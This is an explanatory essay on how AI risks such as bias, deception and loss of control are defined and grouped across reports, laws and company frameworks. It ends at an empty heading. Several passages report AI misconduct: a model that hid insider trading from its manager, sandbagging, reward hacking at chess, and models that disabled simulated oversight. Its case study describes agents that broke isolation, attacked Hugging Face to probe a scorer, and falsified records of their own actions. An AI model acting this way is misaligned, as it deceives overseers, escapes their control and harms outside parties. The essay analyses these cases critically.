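# How AI Risks Are Named and Grouped in Public and Policy Writing

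## What does it mean to group AI risks, and why can it mislead?

To group AI risks is to place several distinct dangers of artificial intelligence in one list, category or sentence, so that people read them together. Legislators do it when they draft a law, companies when they publish a safety policy, and journalists when they need one paragraph of background. An invented sentence of the usual kind runs:

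> AI systems deceive their makers, discriminate against users and may soon escape human control.

The grammar suggests three items of the same sort, but each clause is a different kind of claim. "Deceive their makers" reports behaviour: somebody watched a system, most likely in a test, and recorded it giving its developers false information. A sceptic can go and read the record. "Discriminate against users" reports a disparity that somebody measured. One output rarely shows it; a researcher has to compare outcomes for different groups over many cases, and then argue that the difference is unfair. "May soon escape human control" is a forecast, and "may" and "soon" are loose enough that nothing that happens next year would count against it. (All three terms also have competing definitions.)

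The evidence behind the forecast also differs in kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, treats loss of control as a set of hypothesised scenarios. The experts it cites disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence that systems have some of the abilities involved, such as resisting shutdown, but concludes that current systems still cannot bring about a full loss of control.

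The sentence also doesn't tell a reader how the three dangers relate, since it connects them only with "and". Deception may be a step towards escape, one flaw in training may produce both the deception and the discrimination, or the three may have nothing in common beyond the word "AI". The difference matters to anyone deciding how to spend a budget. Money spent on detecting deception also buys some protection against loss of control if deception is a step towards escape, but not if the dangers are unrelated.

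Joining two risks with "and" can also lead readers to judge one by the evidence for the other. Someone who has read good studies of biased hiring software may also trust the forecast, though the studies don't support it, and someone who finds the forecast silly may dismiss the hiring studies too.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Some of the confusion comes from the words "hazard", "risk" and "harm". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A harm, in the strict sense, is damage that has already occurred. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and the summaries sometimes list an allergy the patient doesn't have. Relying on those summaries is a hazard. The risk combines how likely a false summary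 is to change someone's treatment with how badly the patient would suffer. The harm is the injury to a patient who was given the wrong drug because of a false summary.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, and uses an example to show the difference. The hazard is a language model that produces biased text, which disproportionately hurts or favours some groups. Identifying the hazard does not show how much to worry about it, so Khlaaf also rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings are illustrative and do not measure any particular model.

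*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that even when both numbers are known, the answer depends on what one counts as the event. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million harms somebody. The probability of harm in any single conversation is negligible, but the probability of at least one harmful conversation among n independent ones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% when p is one in a million and n is a million. The same chatbot can therefore look low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether one counts single conversations or a million together. Some events, such as somebody using AI to build a biological weapon, do not happen often enough for anyone to estimate a rate. A list that includes both biased text and bioweapons may therefore have a measurable frequency in one row and a judgement in the next, both under the heading "risk".

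A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named categories by a stated principle, such as the kind of damage. AIAAIC, an independent group that keeps a public repository of AI incidents, examined a selection of published taxonomies of risks and harms. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) reports that the specialists who compiled them also regularly confuse the two. Microsoft listed "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. The researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell listed security breaches as harms, alongside monetary loss. In a paper on language models, Google DeepMind researchers used "risk" and "harm" as synonyms.

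The piece is a short op-ed about selected examples, so it shows that prominent people make the mistake but not how common the mistake is. Pownall and Kanayama also slip when they describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out the probability that makes something a risk.

AIAAIC's own scheme shows how hard it is to reserve the word "harm" for damage that has already happened. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts damage into nine types, from physical to environmental, and deliberately leaves out causes so that the scheme works for any technology. But it asks annotators to mark each harm as "actual" or "potential", so "harm" also covers damage that has not happened. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses separate terms. An "AI incident" leads to harm, while an "AI hazard" could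 plausibly lead to an incident. A fault in a recruiter's tool that has unlawfully denied applicants jobs would be an incident, while the same fault discovered before launch would be a hazard.

In a larger survey, *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. They found the problem well beyond these two words, with people using one word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

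By these definitions, the example sentence mixes harms, hazards and risks. Discrimination is a harm if someone has already been denied a loan because of it. Deception of developers in a laboratory is a hazard, at least until someone relies on the false information. Escape from human control is a risk, but the sentence doesn't state its probability or severity.

### Causal claims and framing

A causal claim is a statement that one thing brings about another under stated conditions, which evidence can support or undermine. An example is "Training a hiring model on the decisions of managers who favoured men makes it rank women lower." An engineer can test this by retraining the model on different records and comparing the rankings.

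Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasize and what words to use. When a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, its developer may call the error a "hallucination", while the patient's lawyer may call it "dangerous medical advice". Both descriptions may be accurate, and neither explains why the error happened, but the first draws attention to a technical quirk and the second to a person who could have died.

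Escalatory framing is wording or ordering that makes a threat feel larger or more urgent without adding a causal claim or evidence. For example, an editor might change "the model gave false answers in a test" to "AI is learning to lie to us". Such framing also appears in academic writing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. They describe a "rhetorical escalation" in the scenarios, with phrases such as "going rogue" and "gaining the upper hand". Their review is openly critical of the field, and a scenario described this way may still be sound. Framing that makes a danger feel smaller than the evidence warrants deserves the same suspicion, and the term "hallucination" may be an example.

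### Four reasons for putting risks together

People put risks together for at least four reasons, and the reasons support very different conclusions.

| Reason | What has to be true | What follows if someone reduces one of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | One thing produces all of them | The others shrink too, if the fix removes the cause itself |
| Causal chain | One risk leads to another | Later links become less likely; earlier ones stay as they were |
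| Shared remedy or regulator | One measure or one body can deal with all of them | The others shrink only if the same measure reaches them |
| Shared salience | The same audience cares about them at the same time | Nothing |

Bengio and colleagues group invented legal citations, buggy code and bad medical advice by shared cause, under the heading of reliability. They trace many of these failures to the difficulty of predicting and monitoring what a model will do.

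The same report also describes a causal chain. A "misaligned" system, one whose goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown, which would make loss of control more likely. This would connect the first clause of the specimen sentence to the last without involving discrimination. Every step is also conditional, because the system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

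Shared remedies are easier to find than shared causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs the transparency that AI ethicists ask for with the interpretability research that AI safety researchers pursue, because both address the opacity of models. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article, Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Risks can also be grouped because they share a regulator. The EU's AI Act has one definition of risk for harms to health, safety and fundamental rights because one law has to cover them all. Sharing a remedy or a regulator does not make these risks causally related.

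The fact that people are worried about several risks is the weakest basis for drawing conclusions about them as a group, but it is a legitimate reason to list them together. A minister deciding what to discuss at a summit needs to know what people are worried about, whatever the causes.

Nobody can legislate for 1,725 risks one at a time, so some grouping is unavoidable. Groups that are too narrow cause their own problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" covered only catastrophic harms from future systems. Projects on present harms would lose priority, and people who know how to prevent those harms would lose their place in the political discussion. Developers could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules. A broad heading can therefore be the better choice, provided the reader can work out which of the four reasons the writer had for grouping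 the risks. A reader who assumes a different reason will be misled, most often by concluding that the risks share a cause when what they share is a remedy or a period of public attention.

### The warnings of 2023 and the complaint against them

Two short texts from 2023 set much of the pattern for later writing. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter has 31,810 signatories, according to the institute's *Open Letters* page.

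The letter contains four consecutive questions beginning "Should we", about propaganda, the automation of jobs, the creation of nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The stakes rise with each question, but no causal claim connects them. They are linked mainly by a shared remedy, a pause on larger models, which fits some of the risks better than others. For example, GPT-4 would have been just as able to write propaganda during a pause. The letter also proposes narrower measures, including watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

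The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked for comparable attention to the three dangers but did not claim that they work alike or are equally probable. This is grouping by salience. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks.

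The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement's word "alongside" concerned priority, but "on scale with" is a claim about size, which the signed sentence does not support. This is escalatory framing, and readers who met the statement through its headline saw a stronger claim than the one people had signed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, also objected to the grouping, questioning why it singled out extinction and left out climate change.

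The rival complaint, that such warnings distract from harms already happening, dates back to the pause letter. Within days of its publication, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused its backers of fearmongering about imagined "digital minds" while ignoring exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They too grouped harms, by shared cause, since in their account these harms follow from what companies choose to build and deploy. Their claim that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" was too strong, because they had just endorsed its proposal for watermarking synthetic media.

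*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from the same year, gives three reasons for this complaint. It argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for the technology, weakens the case for regulating the firms that make it, and lets a narrow set of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

The crowding-out argument makes a causal claim, so evidence can count against it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the argument premise by premise and judged it largely unsupported, partly because public interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the matter contested, because experimental evidence weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but does not settle what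 happens to funding and regulators' attention. The Future of Life Institute had moved towards its critics by October 2023, when it joined the campaign group Encode Justice in a letter calling for three US policies to address current and future harms together.

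## What do "bias", "deception" and "loss of control" mean?

"Bias", "deception" and "loss of control" each have several established meanings, so an appeal to act on "current and future harms" works only if readers know which harms the words refer to. Each meaning also requires different evidence. Figures that prove bias to a statistician may not persuade a civil-rights lawyer, and behaviour that counts as deception under one published definition does not count under another.

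### Bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the difference between a method's average estimate and the true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where E is the average over many repetitions. If a hospital's model predicts an average stay of three days for patients who stay four, its bias is minus one day. If its predictions are widely scattered but the errors above and below the true values cancel out, it has no bias. Measuring bias requires the true lengths of stay and enough predictions for chance errors to average out. Bias in this sense is different from unfairness, because a model that predicts one day too few for every patient is biased but treats all groups alike.

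In its social sense, bias means unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health systems treated predicted cost as a stand-in for need, and American medicine spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore much sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

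Evidence for bias in the social sense also depends on the choice of measure, and reasonable measures can conflict. For example, a bank's model might flag likely defaulters in two groups of 1,000 borrowers, where 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will default. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of its flags are correct. In group A, it flags 500 people, including 100 who would have repaid, or 20% of the 500 reliable borrowers. In group B, it flags 200 people, including 40 who would have repaid, or 5% of the 800 reliable borrowers. The flags are equally accurate in both groups, but a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan because of a wrong flag.

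Better engineering would remove the conflict only if it removed the errors. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when groups default at different rates and predictions are imperfect, flags that are equally reliable for each group can't also have equal error rates. The bank and a rejected borrower could therefore both calculate their figures correctly, so settling a claim of social bias also requires an argument about which measure matters.

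Recent US federal policy uses "bias" in a political sense. An executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Another order that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models. It gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Factual errors like these are easy to check, but slant on a contested question is harder to measure because there is no true value to compare it with. A tester can ask a model matched questions about left-wing and right-wing politicians and have people from both parties rate the answers, but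 someone still has to decide what counts as a neutral answer.

The political and social senses of "bias" can conflict. A developer who adjusts a model so that it stops drawing every doctor as a man reduces bias in the social sense, but a critic may accuse the developer of adding bias in the political sense. "Automation bias" is a fault in people rather than in the model. Bengio and colleagues define it as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

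### Deception

Definitions of deception differ mainly in what they require to happen inside the system. Bengio and colleagues define it purely by outputs and effects, as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others", and say in a note that they do not assume AI systems are conscious. To show deception of this kind, a researcher has to run many trials and check what people believed afterwards. One experiment they describe comes close, and its result does not depend on the model having had a plan. Training a model on human evaluators' feedback made it better at convincing them that its answers were right, but did not make it right more often.

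A definition this broad may include ordinary error. For example, a chatbot that regularly invents court cases also leaves lawyers with false beliefs. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Park and colleagues narrow the term by requiring that the false beliefs serve some outcome other than the truth. Researchers then have to show that the system's false statements depend on what it gains from them, for instance by changing the reward and seeing whether the statements change with it. An invented court case that gains the system nothing would not count as deception.

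*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a stricter definition of deception. It holds that a deceiver must mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A researcher must therefore show that the system had the right answer at the time. The paper cites a formal framework by Ward and colleagues (2023) as a careful treatment of deception. That framework makes intent testable without asking what a machine experiences. Roughly, a system intends to cause a false belief if causing it was a reason for its choice, so that it would have had no reason to make that choice if the listener were certain to hold the belief anyway.

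A well-known experiment shows how much the choice of definition matters. Researchers gave a model a fictional stock portfolio to manage, told it that the company needed better results, and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It wrote in its reasoning, "I can't admit to acting on insider information". This suggests that the model privately had an accurate picture of why it had traded, which the strict definition requires.

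Whether a model's answer counts as deception depends on how far its written reasoning (its "chain of thought") reflects the process that produces the answer, and researchers dispute this. In one study, researchers gave models a hint to the answer to a multiple-choice question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning usually omitted the hint. Reasoning that omits a cause of the answer is imperfect evidence of what the model "privately" held. Some researchers interpret the omission as concealment. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody has worked out how often such omissions would be expected by chance.

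### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that sends users threats nobody intended is misbehaving, but that alone doesn't meet the definition. They focus on active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, and distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer direct what happens.

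Their 2025 edition had required only that there be no clear path to regaining control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* kept that older wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency response, adopts the newer version because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of urgency. On this account, even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely with no say in how the world runs.

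Other writers use "loss of control" far more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help detect loss-of-control events, says that a chatbot getting round a guardrail technically counts as one. It also says that loss of control comes in degrees and can build up through drift and dependency. A policy practitioner interviewed for the study called the term "poorly defined to date". Loss of control in this sense happens every day, so a reader who has the catastrophic sense in mind will badly misread a report that it has happened.

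Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Influence over the things around us is only part of this, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty scheduling system stops food reaching a city, the residents have lost control of something they care about, though the software has no meaningful control over anything. The definition is useful because a writer who applies it has to name who has lost control and of what, but it is also very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense have existed for a long time, so calling a danger "loss of control" is not enough to show that it is new or grave.

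California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law's definition of catastrophic risk instead refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The reporting test therefore depends on physical harm, while Bengio and colleagues' test depends on whether anyone can recover control. An hour's loss of control that injured one person would meet only the reporting test, and a permanent loss of control that hurt no one would meet only Bengio and colleagues' test.

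The law lists deception separately. If a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the developer must report it, even if no injury results. This applies only when the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Evaluators can't wait for a catastrophe to show that loss of control is possible, so they look for the capabilities it would require. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratories, but they lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably complete steps needed to copy themselves to new machines, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks.

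Some of that evidence quickly became outdated. The February assessment used an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, put the doubling time for mostly software tasks at about 3.6 months.

Evaluators have since become more worried, though none of the assessments below finds that a system could cause loss of control in the February report's sense. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against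 attempts to find and stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The matching conclusion in the *Singapore Consensus*, from August, rests on Bengio and colleagues' report, so it adds little independent evidence. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

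METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. All these judgements apply to models from July 2026 or earlier.

### The objection to mental words

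The word "deception" suggests a mind, and researchers often use terms that suggest one more strongly, writing that models "scheme", "pretend" or "know" that someone is testing them. In AI research, scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with an earlier effort to teach language to apes.

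In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist, had hoped for the same result from a chimp named Nim. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, counted what happened, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. Nim's longest-known sentence, of 16 signs, was one request for an orange, repeated in jumbled order. After Terrace published the analysis in 1979, the field lost its funding.

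Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks the same mistakes. One of their four criticisms is that it relies on anecdotes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a story on American television in which GPT-4 needed to get past a visual puzzle that screens out bots. It went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people, and claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker would help. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls this version wildly misleading. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model couldn't do. The false excuse is still worth knowing about, but a human came up with part of the plan that makes the story frightening.

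They also complain that studies often lack a hypothesis and a control condition. In work on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. This result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. They find the main result of a study of cheating at chess more convincing, since OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may simply be bad ones.

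The third complaint is that the theory is weak, since researchers haven't settled what would count as scheming. Many experiments tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then give it a conflicting instruction. When the model wavers between continuing its work and obeying an order to shut down, the finding sounds sinister. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Nobody would call its wavering an existential risk, although the test has the same structure.

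The last criticism from Summerfield and colleagues, of exaggerated interpretation, bears most directly on vocabulary. One paper concluded that language models "often know when they are being evaluated", because models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use at better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, which doesn't imply that it knows whether its own computer is indoors. Later evidence answers part of this objection. Bengio and colleagues reproduce passages that o3 wrote during evaluations, in which it raised the possibility that the task was a test.

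Much of the argument depends on separating capability from propensity. A model has the capability to block its own shutdown if it can do so when asked, and the propensity if it tries to do so unasked, even if it fails. Summerfield and colleagues accept that capability alone creates a risk, but of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. For example, a contrived story in which blackmail is the only way to reach a goal can show that a model is able to write a blackmail note, but it reveals little about how often the model would do so in actual use.

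Summerfield and colleagues give reasons to expect that scheming might happen. Training can reward the wrong thing, models learn from text full of people scheming, and agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody specified. The researchers do not call scheming impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and they ask for better methods because they take the risk seriously.

### The defence from prediction

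People who defend mental vocabulary mostly argue that it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives, not that models have inner lives. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes this as treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, because doing so is the most effective way to predict and explain some systems. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its code. On this view, "the model wants to pass the test" is a hypothesis about what the model will do next, and it is false if the model does something else.

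METR's use of "motive" is close to this, since it means only whether agents might attempt harmful actions. Summerfield and colleagues also grant that a functional reading of mental words can be reasonable, but they object that many experiments don't justify it. They argue that a model can play many parts, and that an actor's willingness to betray friends on stage reveals nothing about how the actor behaves at home. Much of the dispute is therefore empirical. A mental word is useful if the goal that researchers attribute to a model in one setting predicts its behaviour in others. If the behaviour vanishes when the cover story changes, "following a script" is the better description.

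Summerfield and colleagues anticipate further replies from defenders. One is that a single alarming case is enough when the worst outcome is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. Only repeated observation can show whether the player cheats or made a mistake, and higher stakes don't change what one bad call proves. Another reply is that models improve so fast that slow, careful studies arrive too late. Here the researchers concede that a rough early report is sometimes justified.

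### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible.

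The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a method for producing answers, but according to METR, they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating. Some agents joined the attack after writing that the attack was outside their assigned task. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications.

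Was this a loss of control? The definitions disagree.

| Definition | What it requires | The break-in, on METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Recovery is extremely costly or impossible | Not met: activity fell sharply by the end of 13 July, after many runs had ended |
| SB 53's reporting rule | Death or bodily injury | Not met: METR describes no injuries |
| Chin and colleagues | Somebody can no longer set goals or reliably achieve them | Met in part: OpenAI failed to keep the agents apart, and Hugging Face failed to keep them out |
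| *Signals in the Noise* | A system gets round a safeguard | Met |

METR's investigation stopped at 13 July and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so the first answer covers only part of the episode.

The evidence for deception is better than in most laboratory studies because nobody had told the agents to mislead anyone, the company they attacked was real, and METR could count behaviour across about 1,300 transcripts instead of relying on one striking exchange. The falsified records were aimed at a scoring program, and it is debatable whether a program can hold a false belief. But people also read those records. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, notes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents' techniques had altered some of the logs the team was using.

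Some of the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* still apply. METR had no control group, inferred motives from written reasoning, and had so much text that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The word "believed" in METR's account helps explain what the agents did. They were worried about a check that did not exist. Someone who knew only how the scorer really worked would have expected agents with correct answers to hand them in. Instead, because they believed the check was real, agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answers, and hundreds worked on ways to hide the evidence. One could avoid the mental word by writing that the agents repeatedly wrote as if there were a check and later acted accordingly, but this description is longer and leads to the same predictions.

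Other mental words in the accounts explain less. METR writes that agents expressed "great excitement" on finding the message board, which describes the tone of their text but explains little of what followed. Cotra credits them with "peer altruism" because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The claim of altruism could be tested if the volunteers had something to lose. But METR observes that the volunteers sometimes included agents that believed they were already disqualified, and these agents risked little.

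Cotra also uses the vocabulary to make forecasts, so it can be tested against what happens. In August 2026, she expected that agents would probably be capable of establishing a covert rogue deployment within six months, and argued that another jump in ambition and deceptiveness could give them the motive. A reader of her post suggested a simpler account, in which the system tries very hard to complete its task and hides information because doing so helps. The two accounts agree about July but differ on what such agents would do when no score was at stake.

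### "Went rogue"

Many news stories described AI agents as "going rogue". In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli writes of having lost count of them. Navaroli advises journalists against such phrases, arguing that they repeat the companies' own humanising language and take attention away from flaws that people designed into the systems. The column also cites a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency tells reporters to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

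The advice is sound for this phrase. METR's evidence is that the agents used forbidden means to pursue a passing score, which the test rewarded, whereas "went rogue" suggests that they abandoned their purpose. The phrase also doesn't distinguish an attack on a scorer from a theft of answers or an attempt to escape. It is accurate in one respect, since some agents recorded that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. "Rogue" can also be precise when a writer defines it, as METR does with "rogue deployment". The July agents don't clearly fit that definition, because OpenAI had started their runs itself, though it had not permitted their conduct.

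Navaroli's own comparison errs the other way. Navaroli likens the agents to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, with "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". "Motivation" is a mental word too, and a child getting online to play a game is a poor comparison for 700 agents making a coordinated attack on another company. The Associated Press's rule has a similar drawback if reporters apply it strictly. Reporters who could not mention what the agents took to be true would struggle to explain why the agents didn't just submit their answers.

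Neutral wording can still convey that an event was serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) titled an incident in its own cyber testing "unsanctioned agent behaviour", and wrote in its summary that the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. "Unsanctioned" means that the agents crossed a limit somebody had set, without implying anything about their character.

The choice of verb matters more in law, where it can decide who has to answer for an outcome. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) tabulates human-like terms from AI policy and recommends that statutes use operational verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank". It would keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect. In place of "AI verifies identity", a law would state which contractor runs a face-matching algorithm, who trained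 it, on what data, and how close a match has to be. A regulator can test a system against a threshold for matching faces, but not against a requirement that it "recognise" people. (Whether human-like wording changes what ordinary readers think is a separate, experimental question.)

Brookings goes too far when it says these systems have no intent or understanding, which is part of what the researchers dispute. Its advice doesn't depend on that claim. A sentence about the July break-in can keep the useful mental word "believed" and still name the people responsible: "OpenAI gave some of its agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they believed that a scoring program would catch them cheating."

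## How do official reports, laws and company frameworks group AI risks?

Some official documents group AI risks by how the harm begins, and others by how large it could become or which part of life it affects. The same risk can therefore appear under different headings in different documents, and some leave it out.

The documents also serve different purposes. The Bletchley Declaration is a joint statement that 28 countries and the European Union signed in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. Governments at the summit also started the International AI Safety Report. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 regulate companies that develop the most capable models. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, a month after it and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set limits on severe risks. Slattery and colleagues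 drew up a "domain taxonomy" to sort the risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository.

| Document | Categories | Sorting principle | Bias | Deception | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Risks in daily life; risks from "frontier" AI | How advanced the AI is, then whether anyone intends harm | Daily life | Daily life, as deceptive content | Frontier AI |
| Safety Report, 2025 edition | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | How the harm arises | Malfunctions | No chapter of its own | Malfunctions |
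| Safety Report, 2026 edition | The same three | How the harm arises, for risks at the frontier of capability only | Outside the scope | No chapter of its own | Malfunctions |
| SB 53 | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Size of the damage, then what the model did | Absent | Reportable incident, if a model deceives its developer | Catastrophic risk and reportable incident |
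| RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Weapons; unsupervised crime | Size of the damage, then what the model did | Absent | Absent by name | Absent by name |
| NAVER's framework (2024) | Loss of control; misuse | Whether the danger comes from the system or its user | Absent | No place of its own | One of the two classes |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Seven domains, 24 subdomains | Subject area | Two subdomains of "discrimination & toxicity" | Several subdomains | Several subdomains, none with that name |

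The laws and NAVER's framework, which cover only severe harm, leave out bias. The omission doesn't show that lawmakers or NAVER considered biased systems harmless. California, for example, has separate rules that apply its discrimination law to automated hiring tools.

### Sorting by intent and by size

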